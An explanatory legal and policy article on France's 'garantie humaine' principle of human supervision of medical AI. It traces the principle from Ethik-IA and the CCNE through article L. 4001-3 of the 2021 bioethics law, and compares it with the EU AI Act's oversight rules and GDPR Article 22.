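# "Garantie humaine": the French principle of human supervision of AI in health care

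## What is the "garantie humaine", and who proposed it?

The *garantie humaine*, or "human guarantee", is the French principle that algorithms may be used in health care only under human supervision. People must check an algorithm's output and be able to correct it or set it aside. This applies to each patient, whose doctor decides what to do with a suggested diagnosis, and to the algorithm's record over months of use, which someone must review. David Gruson, a former hospital director, and his group Ethik-IA have promoted the principle since 2017. Many in France hold that it entered the law with the bioethics act of 2 August 2021, and CESE (2025), an assembly that advises the government, calls it part of the law.

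These algorithms mostly help with diagnosis. A developer trains a program on many scans or photographs that doctors have already diagnosed, until it can detect the same disease in a new image. The program then gives a doctor a suggestion, often with a figure for how certain the result is. Radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology were among the first specialties to have many such tools, because they depend on images.

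France's national ethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), dates from 1983. Its opinions on medicine and biology are influential but not binding. Since 2011 it has also had to organise a public debate before parliament revises the bioethics law, which covers subjects such as embryo research, genetic testing and organ donation. Only France revises its bioethics law regularly. According to the CCNE's *Avis 129* (2018), the laws of 1994 and 2004 required a revision every five years, a deadline parliament never met, and the law of 2011 required one within seven years.

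Two other public bodies are relevant, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) and the CNIL. The HAS is the national authority on the quality of care and issues recommendations on good practice. The CNIL is the data protection authority, so it oversees how patients' data is handled, not the accuracy of diagnoses.

### Gruson and Ethik-IA

Gruson had run a university hospital and advised a prime minister on health before he left the Fédération hospitalière de France, the federation of public hospitals, in September 2017. Ethik-IA began as an informal group of health professionals and people who worked on medical algorithms. According to a January 2018 news item in Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d’Ethik A*, the group wanted a narrow path between total deregulation and excessive caution that would leave other countries to develop the technology. The group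 called this path the *garantie humaine*.

In February 2018 the group published five "keys" to regulation, which Gruson (2019) reprinted in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*. One is the *garantie humaine*. The others are patient information and consent, rules graded by the sensitivity of the data, help for professions that AI will change, and independent outside supervision. Gruson thought France could apply most of this through recommendations on good practice, without new legislation.

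By his account, Ethik-IA had no funds at that stage, and its members worked for it from their academic posts and out of civic commitment. In July 2019 he joined Jouve, a French company with its own data centres, and he mentioned the move when he next testified to parliament. He was employed in the industry when he later spoke in favour of light regulation.

### The argument to parliament

On 23 October 2018 Gruson appeared before the deputies preparing the revision of the bioethics law. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018), the lower house's minutes of the hearing, gives his reasoning at length. He ranked the ethical risks in a pyramid, from most to least important. The order is a little surprising given that he was asking for a safeguard.

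Gruson ranked too little innovation first. His main example was chronic kidney failure. He argued that French payment rules favoured dialysis in large centres, with three sessions a week, over home dialysis and transplants, although these often suit patients better. Comparing the number of kidney patients in an area with its rates of home dialysis and transplants could show where care was going wrong. He argued that this kind of harm was already visible, while the harms of AI were still only possible, so a strict law would prolong real damage in order to prevent hypothetical damage. The example supports his argument less than he claimed. Gruson granted that comparing such figures is hardly an elaborate form of AI, and the fault he described lay largely in how France paid for dialysis. The example is therefore little evidence of how many patients suffer because they lack a diagnostic algorithm.

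Gruson next argued that over-regulation would send patients to companies abroad. That April the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised an algorithm that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from pictures of the retina. Gruson imagined a patient whose doctor suspects the disease and offers a referral to an ophthalmologist. The patient asks for the picture instead, to e-mail it to the American company that has the reliable algorithm. French ethical rules would not apply to that company. Access would also depend on what the patient could afford, which would threaten the solidarity on which French social security rests. Gruson gave the deputies no evidence that patients were behaving this way.

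Gruson then turned to the risks of AI itself. If an algorithm proposes a treatment with 99% certainty, based on hundreds of thousands of cases, the doctor is still legally free to disagree. But in practice, he told the Assemblée nationale, the doctor may become a *presse-bouton*, someone who presses the button and no longer steps back to question the answer. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is usually called automation bias.

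Patients face a similar pressure, which he illustrated with Netflix. The service offers him a series that 99% of viewers liked, and the more he watches, the better it predicts what he will want. He can always refuse, but he does so less and less, and it takes an effort to remember everything he is missing. A patient's consent to treatment could weaken in the same way, even if the patient keeps every legal right.

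The remaining danger was that individuals would lose out to the general good. Gruson described machine learning as a process that discards aberrant data, which in medicine represent people. This description is loose, but a program that developers tune for low average error can indeed do badly on unusual patients and still score well. His example raised a different problem. A system might conclude, in the interest of the greatest number, that a very expensive therapy for people at the end of life is not worth offering. That would follow from the goal somebody had set for the system, even if the system handled unusual cases perfectly.

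He worried most about all of these together. A tool that visibly improved the health system would leave nearly everyone satisfied, and the losses would build up without anyone noticing. This seems to be the best argument in the hearing for the *garantie humaine*, because if satisfaction hides the damage, someone has to look for it rather than wait for complaints.

### What he wanted in the law, and what he wanted kept out

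Gruson asked for two additions to the law. The first would require doctors to tell patients beforehand that an algorithm will help with the decision. The second would state the principle itself, making the use of algorithmic medicine depend on human supervision of the process. He wanted to leave everything else to good practice under the HAS.

Gruson spent nearly as much time on what parliament should not do. He opposed calls for developers to publish their source code, arguing that no one would invest several million euros in a diagnostic program and then give it away, that a less scrupulous competitor would take it, and that code is useless to patients. The last point is true of most patients, but it is not an argument against inspection by experts bound to confidentiality, and Gruson accepted that checks before sale should include the code.

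He based this on a distinction between technical control and quality control that he drew from his years as a hospital director. When he bought an MRI scanner, he took medical advice and made sure that the manufacturer had carried out the technical control the law requires before sale. In his view, an algorithm needs the same control, repeated over time, and the producer must answer for it. Quality control, which includes the *garantie humaine*, begins with the data, which must be medically relevant and collected with patients' consent. It continues once the tool is in use, by checking whether the algorithm still gives good diagnoses a year on and whether its users supervise it closely enough to limit the ethical side effects. Publishing the code would not show either of these things.

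He feared that a new regulator for algorithms would be too general and too slow, and that even six months spent setting one up could do France irreparable harm while the technology moved on. The HAS, by contrast, already existed.

On liability, Gruson told the Assemblée nationale that existing French law already makes the user, whether doctor or hospital, liable for damage in ordinary use, and the producer liable for a defective product. But he saw one gap, because a producer can escape liability for a risk that nobody could have known about when the product went on sale. An algorithm that keeps learning may change so much after its first version that the producer could invoke this exception, leaving the injured patient without compensation. No such case had arisen, but Gruson wanted Europe to design a no-fault scheme for it. He thought a purely French scheme would put French developers at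 a disadvantage.

### The second opinion and the review panel

He offered the deputies two ways of putting the principle into practice. The first, developed with the Société française de télémédecine, is a remote second opinion. When the algorithm proposes a treatment, the doctor consults a more specialised colleague by telemedicine before deciding. The colleague's view gives the doctor a reason to step back and reconsider. In Ethik-IA's version, the patient can also ask for a second opinion. This protects the patient only if someone has doubts, and a doctor who already approves the algorithm's proposals automatically will not have any.

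The *collège de garantie humaine*, or review panel, would check diagnoses regularly, whether or not anyone had doubted them. A hospital or region would bring together doctors, other carers and patient representatives. Every two or three months, they would take 20 or 30 files in which an algorithm had given a diagnosis and get a fresh human opinion on each. The panel would then judge whether the algorithm was still medically effective and whether the three risks (delegation by the doctor, erosion of consent, neglect of the individual) remained under control. It would review between 80 and 180 files a year, too late to help most of the patients concerned. Its value would be in assessing the algorithm, and whether so small a sample is enough for that is an empirical question.

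Gruson added detail on 4 September 2019, before the committee examining the bioethics bill, which at that point did not contain the expression *garantie humaine*. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2019), the panel would review adverse events, selected by medical severity or risk factors, and files drawn at random. It would ask what the doctors would have done without the AI. Gruson also narrowed the principle, saying that humans need to supervise only the "critical points", which have to be identified for each tool, because supervising every step would stifle innovation.

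He was not worried by algorithms whose inner workings nobody can follow. He said he did not really know how his car worked either, but he could tell when it wasn't working. Errors in diagnostic software are harder to notice than a car breaking down, because a missed tumour looks exactly like a healthy scan until something else reveals it, which is presumably the reason for having a panel.

Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national medical council, had more reservations at the same hearing, speaking in a personal capacity. Under the bill, doctors were to explain the algorithm to patients, but he said the great majority would be unable to because nobody had trained them for it. They would be responsible for the decision without the means to exercise that responsibility. His objection applies to human supervision more generally, since supervision is worth little if the supervisors cannot judge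 what they are supervising. Uzan wanted training for doctors, and he wanted algorithms certified before they were used in consultations.

### From Ethik-IA to the CCNE

The CCNE had already adopted the idea by the time of the 2018 hearing. In opinion 129, published on 25 September 2018 as its contribution to the revision, it proposed writing "the fundamental principle" of a *garantie humaine* into law. It defined this as human supervision of any use of digital technology in health, and a duty to offer anyone who wishes, at any time, a human contact who can give them all the information about their care. The committee named three ways to provide this guarantee: regular targeted and random checks of algorithms' suggestions; a second human medical opinion at the request of a patient or professional; and final control by the health professional, who decides with the patient.

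Taken literally, "any use of digital technology" would include an electronic appointment book. Gruson's "critical points" of the following year are much narrower.

The rest of the chapter is close to his programme. The CCNE wanted as little binding law as possible and held that obstructive regulation would itself be unethical. It favoured flexible rules, perhaps overseen by the HAS, wanted patients informed in advance, and saw no urgent need for a new compensation scheme. It differed from him most clearly in the two major ethical issues it listed for algorithmic medicine, the patient's loss of a say in treatment and the neglect of individual circumstances. It addressed the button-pressing doctor only by requiring that a professional keep final control.

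The closeness comes from a working group on digital technology and health that the CCNE commissioned in spring 2018. Gruson led it jointly with Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist and member of the committee, and told the deputies that the group's conclusions had supplied a good part of the digital chapter. The group's report, the CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), came out on 19 November, after the opinion that drew on its work. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE alerte sur les risques de l’usage galopant du numérique*, the committee followed every proposal except one to turn the CCNE into a national ethics committee with a wider remit.

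The passages on targeted and random checks and on the second human opinion are older still, and appear almost word for word in the keys that Gruson dates to February 2018. The full committee debated and adopted the opinion, so the approval was its own. But the man who proposed the principle had also helped to prepare the text that endorsed it, so the CCNE is not a second, independent source for the idea.

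Eight months later, the CCNE used "human guarantee" in a rather different sense. In Opinion 130, *Big data and health* (2019), the term concerns how developers build algorithms from large collections of data. Humans must answer for the quality of the training data, for whether the chosen method suits the question, and for testing the results on an independent set of data. They must do so repeatedly, because new data can undermine a result that was once sound. The committee's reason recalls the *presse-bouton*. People attribute an objectivity to mathematical models that leads them to trust the models too much, which can increase the risk of error.

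Gruson had assigned much of this work to the producer or to the early stage of quality control, well before any panel meets. The CCNE also differed from him on who should do it. In its fourth recommendation, it asked for independent authorities to give these guarantees, whereas the panel Gruson had described to the deputies would sit inside the hospital and include the professionals who use the tool.

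## What does the 2021 bioethics law require?

Gruson had asked parliament to make doctors tell their patients about the algorithm, and to make its use depend on human supervision. The law includes the duty to tell patients but does not explicitly state the principle of human supervision. Article 17 of the act of 2 August 2021 adds a single article, L. 4001-3, to the Public Health Code. That article does not contain the words *garantie humaine*, and none of its paragraphs requires a human to review an algorithm's output.

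### Article L. 4001-3, paragraph by paragraph

The article has four paragraphs in the official text, *Loi no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* (2021). Paragraph I applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device for prevention, diagnosis or care, and the device contains an algorithm that learned from "données massives" (very large collections of data). The professional must make sure that the patient knows about the algorithm and, where relevant, the resulting interpretation.

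The professional only has to make sure that the patient has been informed, so a colleague or a secretary can tell the patient. Paragraph I gives the patient a right to know about the algorithm but does not require the patient's consent to it. Earlier versions of the bill required the patient to be informed beforehand (*au préalable*). The final text omits those words, but its past tense (the patient "en a été informée") still suggests that the information comes first, and a doctor would be unwise to rely on the omission.

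The definition of the device fits machine learning. It excludes programs that apply hand-written rules, even if doctors rely heavily on them. The article sets no numerical threshold for "massive" data.

Paragraph II covers the other professionals concerned, such as a surgeon who receives a radiologist's report. They must know that a colleague used the algorithm and have access to the patient data entered into it and to the results. This is less than a duty to keep records, because the paragraph sets no storage period.

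Paragraph III requires designers to ensure the *explicabilité* of the algorithm's working for its users, presumably the professionals. The article does not define the word. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu takes it to mean that the manufacturer must be able to explain how the machine reached its decision. This is difficult with a neural network, because its developers usually cannot give reasons for one result as a doctor could. They can describe the images it learned from and its error rate, and can often highlight the part of an X-ray that most influenced a result. In an unofficial English translation by French Business Law, designers must make it "easy for users to understand how it works", which a good manual might achieve. The French allows both readings, and manufacturers have an obvious interest in the second, which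 is easier to satisfy.

Under paragraph IV, the minister of health must issue an order specifying the nature of the devices the article covers and their conditions of use, after receiving opinions from the HAS and the CNIL.

### Does the article contain the principle?

Article 17 of the law sets out duties to inform the patient, to give professionals access to the data and results, and to explain how the product works. A doctor could perform all of them without ever questioning a result. Many people nevertheless hold that the law requires human supervision. Le Quotidien du Médecin's article presents article 17 as the text that enshrines the *garantie humaine* in the Public Health Code, and Théard-Jallu sums up the idea as humans keeping control over the machine and staying at the heart of the decision. The duties the newspaper then lists are the same ones as in the law.

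The claim still has some merit. The law presupposes that a professional is involved between the algorithm and the patient, because someone has to decide to use the device and make sure the patient is told the interpretation. To supervise the device, a doctor also needs access to the data and an explanation of the algorithm, because without them the doctor cannot check a result.

But paragraph I assumes that a doctor is involved without requiring it. If a company offered patients a device that diagnosed them with no professional involved, paragraph I would not forbid this, because it applies only when a professional has decided to use the device. The law also does not include Gruson's review panel or second opinion. The *garantie humaine* clearly inspired article 17, and it is fair to credit Gruson and the CCNE with that, but "enshrined" is wrong as a description of what the text requires.

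### What parliament took out

Earlier versions of the bill included more on human control. When the Assemblée nationale heard Gruson in September 2019, Agnès Firmin Le Bodo, who chaired the special committee on the bill, pointed out that AI had never featured in a bioethics law before. Over the next two years, the deputies repeatedly rewrote the relevant clause, which was then article 11. Philippe Berta, the *rapporteur*, or deputy steering this part of the bill, proposed the amendments.

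The bill at first provided that a health professional would take part in adapting the algorithm's parameters, the settings that affect its output. One such setting might be how probable a fracture must be before the program reports it. Berta's *Amendement no 2322* (2019), which the deputies adopted, made this stricter by prohibiting any change to the parameters without a health professional's involvement. The rule covered the settings but not the results, so a hospital could have complied by having a doctor approve the settings on the day of installation and then leaving the program to run.

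By the following summer the rule was gone. The text of Berta's *Amendement no 1469* (2020) required professionals to inform patients beforehand. It also required *traçabilité*, a record of what the algorithm did and the data it used. The minister was to decide how long to keep these records after consulting the CNIL. The four aims in Berta's explanatory note included guaranteeing that a health professional validates the results and preventing the system from working as a "black box". The amendment's text doesn't mention validation, so the clearest statement in favour of human review in these amendments is in a note with no legal force. Courts sometimes consult such notes when a law is unclear, but parliament later replaced the whole text to which this note belonged.

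The version that came back from the Senate in 2021 provided that no medical decision could rest solely on an algorithm, a rule much closer to Gruson's principle. Deleting this rule was the first stated aim of Berta's *Amendement no 1042* (2021), dated 28 May. The deputies adopted the amendment, and its note gives no reason for the deletion.

One possible reason is that the rule seemed redundant, because data protection law already restricts automated decisions. Another is that it might have applied to useful devices. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose through the night arguably takes medical decisions on the basis of an algorithm alone, and few patients would want a doctor to approve each one. Both explanations are guesses. The loss may also matter less than it seems, since the rule would not have prevented the *presse-bouton*. A doctor who approves every suggestion with a click could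 claim that the decision did not rest solely on the algorithm. Still, the rule would have given patients and courts a plain sentence to rely on, which the present article lacks.

The same amendment narrowed the scope to medical devices. The 2020 text had covered any algorithm that learned from massive data and that professionals used in care. The amendment also replaced the duty to keep records with a right of access. Berta's note still mentions duties of *traçabilité*, although the 2021 text names no such duty. He argued that the ministerial order was needed for legal certainty, so that professionals would know which tools carried these duties.

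Between the end of May and the promulgation of the law in August, parliament also added the designers' duty to ensure explainability and dropped *au préalable* ("beforehand"), although Berta had named prior information among his aims in both 2020 and 2021. The drafters may have thought the past tense already made clear that the information had to come first.

### The older rules that keep humans in charge

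Most of the French rules that protect human decisions are older than article L. 4001-3. The patients' rights act of 4 March 2002 added two of these rules to the Public Health Code. Article L. 1111-2 gives patients a right to information about their health and the care proposed to them. Under article L. 1111-4, patients make decisions about their health together with the professional, and no one may carry out a medical act without their free and informed consent.

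During the debates, an amendment before the Assemblée nationale, proposed by an LGBT federation and based on these two articles, would have required free and informed consent to the algorithm itself. It would also have strengthened the ban on discrimination based on data from health algorithms. The enacted article requires only that the patient be informed. A patient therefore consents to an operation but has no separate right under L. 4001-3 to refuse the software that helped to recommend it.

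Doctors also have a binding code of ethics, part of the Public Health Code, which makes each doctor answerable for his or her own decisions and forbids doctors to give up their professional independence in any form. According to French Business Law's *Article R4127-1*, breaches go before the disciplinary bodies of the medical order, the profession's regulator. The government revised the code in July 2026. AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-691 du 27 juillet 2026* (2026), a summary by the Paris public hospital group, lists the use of AI among the subjects of the revision. A new article, R. 4127-13-1, requires doctors who use digital tools to protect patients' data by following official standards.

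These rules establish who has the right to decide, which Gruson had never doubted. They do little about the *presse-bouton*, because making doctors responsible for the decision does not by itself make them examine the image more carefully.

### A radiologist, a broken wrist and a chatbot

Suppose a woman falls on her wrist and goes to a hospital emergency department. A program marks a suspected fracture on her X-ray, and a radiologist then writes the report. The HAS and the CNIL use fracture detection in emergency departments as an example in their draft guide, Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026), *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*.

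The program is a medical device that was trained on a large collection of images, so it fits the definition in article L. 4001-3. Its designer must explain to the radiologist how it works. The radiologist must make sure that the patient knows about the program and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. The emergency doctor who puts the wrist in plaster must also know about the program and have access to the X-ray and the program's result. The radiologist's obligation to examine the X-ray independently comes from the ordinary duty to make a diagnosis with care, not from this article.

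The law is less clear about who "decides to use" the program. If the hospital bought it and set it to run on every X-ray, the radiologist did not decide to use it. The draft guide distinguishes the deployer, which chooses the system and organises training, from the user, who works with it. In private practice they are often the same person, and the wording of the law suits that case. In a hospital, the law places the duty to inform on an individual professional, although only the hospital can put up notices, change its forms and make sure that every patient gets the information.

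The hospital also has duties under other laws. According to Renner and colleagues, it is responsible for the processing of the patient's data, and a system with a medical purpose needs a CE mark before clinical use. The mark shows that a product meets European requirements. Clinical investigations are exempt from the CE mark requirement, as are devices that hospitals build for their own patients when no equivalent is on the market.

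Now suppose that the woman photographs her X-ray at home and asks a general chatbot whether her wrist is broken. Article L. 4001-3 gives her no rights here, because no health professional has decided to use the chatbot, and a chatbot that its maker does not intend for medical use is not a medical device. A June 2026 leaflet from the HAS (2026) tells patients that AI can inform them but that only a medical professional can make a diagnosis. *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses* (Claereboudt, 2026) reports that the French medicines agency has counted eight cases of adverse effects after someone used AI for a health question, most of them from dosing errors. Eight reports cannot show how common such harm is, but this kind of use can fall entirely outside article 17.

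The article also does not apply if the radiologist pastes the findings into the same chatbot for a second opinion, but the radiologist is still bound by medical secrecy, data protection law and the duty of care. The HAS leaflet for patients describes a broader duty than the article, under which professionals must inform patients whenever they use AI in their care, even if it is not a medical device. If a hospital adapts a general AI system to a medical purpose that its maker did not foresee, Renner and colleagues consider that the result may be a home-made device, which would give the hospital a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

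### Who pays if the program is wrong?

Article L. 4001-3 contains no sanction of its own, as Théard-Jallu pointed out in Le Quotidien du Médecin. A doctor who does not inform patients, or a designer who does not explain the AI, faces consequences only under other rules. She added that the law does not require doctors to verify that the AI is reliable, but she advised them to get proper training, review their insurance and, where appropriate, document what they tell the patient.

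Suppose the program marks nothing, the radiologist agrees, and the wrist turns out to be broken. Renner and colleagues write that France has no special liability regime for professionals who use AI. Under the general law, professionals answer for how they use the tool and how much autonomy they give it, and they remain fully responsible even when AI assists them.

Beroujon (2026), in *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle par le médecin*, agrees that AI has brought no legal revolution. A contract binds only the people who made it, and the patient has no contract with the developer, so Beroujon concludes that the doctor is liable to the patient for a defect in the AI. In private practice, however, the Cour de cassation, the highest court for private disputes, held in 2012 that professionals who use a defective device are liable only if they were at fault. The administrative courts, which deal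 with public hospitals, hold those hospitals liable for defective equipment even without fault. The woman with the broken wrist may therefore find it easier to get compensation from a public hospital than from a private radiologist for the same AI error.

In private practice, the case would depend on whether the doctor was at fault. Beroujon contrasts how easily the old rules adapt in theory with the search for a doctor's fault in an actual case. Missing a fracture is not always negligent, since some fractures are barely visible. An expert would have to judge whether a careful radiologist would have seen this one, and then whether they would have trusted a program that is usually right. If such programs become better than most radiologists, a doctor may also have to justify ignoring one. Liability could then push doctors to accept the program's output, contrary to the purpose of the *garantie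 humaine*.

The patient can also bring a claim against the producer of a defective product. The HAS's scoping note for the guide *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'IA en contexte de soins* (2025) lists the 2024 European product liability directive among the relevant texts, alongside article L. 4001-3. The directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

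### The missing order and the next bioethics law

There was still no sign of the ministerial order in early December 2026, more than five years after parliament called for it. This raises doubt about whether any of the article is in force. Under article 1 of the French Civil Code, a provision that cannot operate without implementing measures takes effect only when those measures do. A doctor who had told patients nothing could argue that, until the minister specifies the nature of the devices, nobody can know which ones the duty covers. Berta's appeal to legal certainty would support this argument.

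The duties to inform and explain probably already apply. Paragraph I contains its own definition of the devices, and a fracture-detection program fits it without further specification by a minister. The HAS evidently takes this view, since it lists the article among the relevant texts and tells patients that professionals must inform them. It is less certain that the duties apply to borderline products, where the amount of training data or the status of medical device is open to dispute.

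The delay matters for the *garantie humaine* because the order must also set the devices' "conditions of use". Under these conditions, a minister could require doctors to confirm every result from certain devices, or hospitals to review a sample of cases. Part of the principle could therefore still enter French law without a new act.

For now, the HAS and the CNIL have filled some of the gap with a guide, adopted in its final version on 18 November 2026. Loupia (2026) reports in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux* that doctors in private practice must check a tool's CE mark, train in its use and validate every decision they make with its help. Frapin (2026) reports in *IA en santé* that the guide creates no new obligation and clarifies rules that were scattered across several texts. Since article L. 4001-3 contains no duty to validate, that duty must rest on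 another rule.

Parliament will soon have an opportunity to add one. The CCNE organised a new round of public debates on bioethics in 2026, with 330 events and about 20,000 participants. Its summary report, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), lists the sudden arrival of AI in care among the changes that have transformed medicine at unprecedented speed. In December the committee issued Opinion 153, which covers AI among other subjects and which it calls a "compass" for the future bioethics law. The government has not yet turned the opinion into a general bill. Deputies passed a bioethics bill at first reading on 2 December, but according to Claereboudt (2026), in *PMA*, it concerns the genetic testing of embryos.

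## Is it the same as "human oversight" in the EU AI Act, and how should it be translated?

The *garantie humaine* overlaps with the human oversight required by the EU's 2024 AI Act but is not identical to it. Under both, a person must be able to reject an algorithm's output. The Act, a regulation, pursues this mainly through product design. The *garantie humaine*, Ethik-IA's principle, mainly concerns how doctors and hospitals use the product, and it includes a regular review of past cases that the Act does not require. People often confuse both with a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For now, that rule does more than either to keep French doctors in charge of decisions.

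### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 applies to providers, meaning whoever develops a high-risk AI system and puts it on the market. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. How much of this a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

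The manufacturer of a program that marks fractures on X-rays might show each mark on top of the original image, list in the manual the fractures the program tends to miss, and let the radiologist delete a mark with one click. If a measure cannot be built into the software, the manufacturer can specify it for the hospital to carry out. For example, the instructions might say that a radiologist must read every image before anyone acts on the result.

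Article 26 applies to deployers, such as the hospital. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority could matter a good deal in a hospital, because a junior doctor on night duty who needs a consultant's permission to go against the program is not really overseeing it.

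These articles make oversight possible but do not ensure that it happens. A radiologist may have every ability listed in Article 14 and still approve each result within two seconds. That may breach professional duty, but the manufacturer has complied with Article 14, and the hospital may well have complied with Article 26. Article 14 itself requires human confirmation of results only when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then, as a rule, separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. This resembles the second opinion that Gruson proposed for medicine, but the Act does not require it there.

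### Which medical systems, and from when

*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano et al., 2025) describes two groups of high-risk systems in health care. The first, listed in Annex III of the Act, includes programs that rank emergency calls or triage emergency patients. The second consists of medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, including tools for diagnosis and screening. A program that only drafts consultation reports will usually belong to neither group.

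Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to any of these systems. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for medical devices, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, approved amendments that postponed both dates. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. According to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the Annex III deadline is now 2 December 2027, and the oversight duties are unchanged. The other new deadline is August 2028, which the Commission had proposed for AI in products such as medical devices. This fits the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), under which the Act takes full effect in 2028.

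Brodersen and colleagues explain that a system already on the market when the duties begin need not comply until someone modifies it substantially, although systems used by public administrations must comply by 2030. They wrote before the postponement, so the cut-off date for being on the market has presumably moved with the deadlines.

The amendments seem to have changed the timing more than the substance. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes them as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and regrets that the changes are more cosmetic than real.

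How Article 14 will apply to medical devices in the long run is less certain. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate reform of medical device law, to move these devices to another section of the Act's list of product laws. Article 14 would then no longer apply to them directly, but the Commission would take it into account when writing requirements into device law. Manufacturers would have a single set of rules to follow. But Article 26 does not apply to products in that other section, so hospitals could lose the duty to assign competent people to oversight, which would affect the *garantie humaine* more than a delay would.

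### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Loupia reports that the final HAS and CNIL guide includes a duty to validate AI-assisted decisions. This duty does not come from Article 14 either. In the February 2026 draft, Renner and colleagues derive a very similar duty from Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means, if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. The patient must have consented explicitly, or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest.

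The draft guide concludes that these conditions are not met in care. No French or EU law expressly authorises automated decisions there or treats the use of AI as serving such a public interest. Consent is possible in principle, but the draft describes it as generally unsuitable and elsewhere mentions the unequal relationship between patients and professionals. So the professional looking after the patient must supervise every care decision made with AI.

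This is convincing for a hospital diagnosis but too broad for some devices. Someone who chooses an automatic insulin pump can understand what it does and explicitly agree to it, so their consent should presumably count.

Under the GDPR, the human's part in a decision must be more than a click of approval. Renner and colleagues cite a December 2023 judgment on credit scores, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to grant or refuse a loan. By analogy, if a doctor almost always follows the program, a court might treat the program's result as the decision. The GDPR may therefore protect patients better against Gruson's *presse-bouton* than the rule that the deputies deleted from the bioethics bill. The patient would still have to show how little attention the doctor had given the result, which would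 be difficult.

According to the draft, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions is meant to protect people's rights, while human oversight under the AI Act is meant to protect the quality and safety of use. The difference is clearest in screening. Suppose a program clears the mammograms it finds normal and no radiologist reads them. Even if the program were excellent and its maker had given the hospital everything Article 14 requires, including the means to reopen any image, no human would have made a decision about the women whose images it cleared. Renner and colleagues consider this contrary to the current rules, however well the program performs, and call for a democratic and ethical debate about what society wants to allow.

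Conversely, if a radiologist carefully reads every image, the decision is human, even if the program's display is too confusing for anyone to tell what it marked. The display would be a problem under Article 14, not Article 22.

The distinction is useful but not absolute, because Article 14 of the AI Act also lists fundamental rights among the things oversight protects. Brodersen and colleagues understate the GDPR's role when they describe human oversight under it as only "indirect", a matter of the data controller's accountability, because Article 22 of the GDPR deals with individual decisions more directly than anything in the AI Act.

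### Does the AI Act "recognise" the French principle?

Ethik-IA maintains that the AI Act recognises the *garantie humaine* in Articles 14 and 26 (Article 29 in the draft). The table compares the Act with the French law and with the principle as Gruson presented it.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Article L. 4001-3 | Ethik-IA's *garantie humaine* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Providers and deployers | Health professionals and designers | Doctors, hospitals and producers |
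| At what moment? | At the design stage and throughout use | When a professional uses the device | Before sale, at the decision, and every two or three months afterwards |
| For which systems? | High-risk systems | Medical devices whose algorithm learned from very large collections of data | Algorithms used in care, at their "critical points" |
| Must patients know? | Only for Annex III systems | Yes | Yes, beforehand |
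| Does anyone review past cases? | Deployers monitor the system, but no panel re-examines files | No | Yes, a review panel that includes patient representatives |
| Does it apply now? | No | Probably, although the minister's order is missing | It is not a legal text |

Ethik-IA's case is reasonable for individual decisions. Article 14 names automation bias, the danger Gruson described to the deputies. It also adjusts oversight to the risk, much as he wanted humans to concentrate on the critical points. The Act goes further than he did in some respects, since providers and deployers that neglect their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

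The claim is wrong about what happens after the decision. A hospital could comply with both articles without asking a second doctor or a patient representative to look at an old file. Deployers must monitor the system and report serious incidents, but they can only report an incident that someone has noticed. The review panel would also draw files at random, so it would have some chance of finding mistakes that nobody had noticed.

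The claim was even weaker when applied to the draft. Article 29 of the Commission's proposal required users to follow the provider's instructions but left them free to organise the oversight measures themselves. Negotiators later added the duty to assign competent people with authority.

The Act also does less than French law to keep patients informed. Its duty to inform patients covers only Annex III systems, so no one has to tell a woman with a broken wrist that a program examined her X-ray. The Article 86 right to an explanation of an individual decision has the same limit. Article L. 4001-3 fills part of this gap, so France will have a reason to keep it once the Act applies. The texts needed to implement the article are missing, and Renner and colleagues strongly encourage professionals to anticipate them.

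### Who influenced whom?

France restricted automated decisions long before Ethik-IA existed. Its data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and administrations and companies from relying on such a profile alone. A 1995 EU directive included a similar right, which the GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced with Article 22.

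Ethik-IA began promoting the *garantie humaine* in 2017, and the CCNE endorsed it in September 2018. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The first of their seven requirements was "human agency and oversight". The guidelines describe several forms of oversight, in which a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system in operation, or decide whether to use it at all. Gruson's second opinion is closest to the first form, and his review panel is closest to monitoring.

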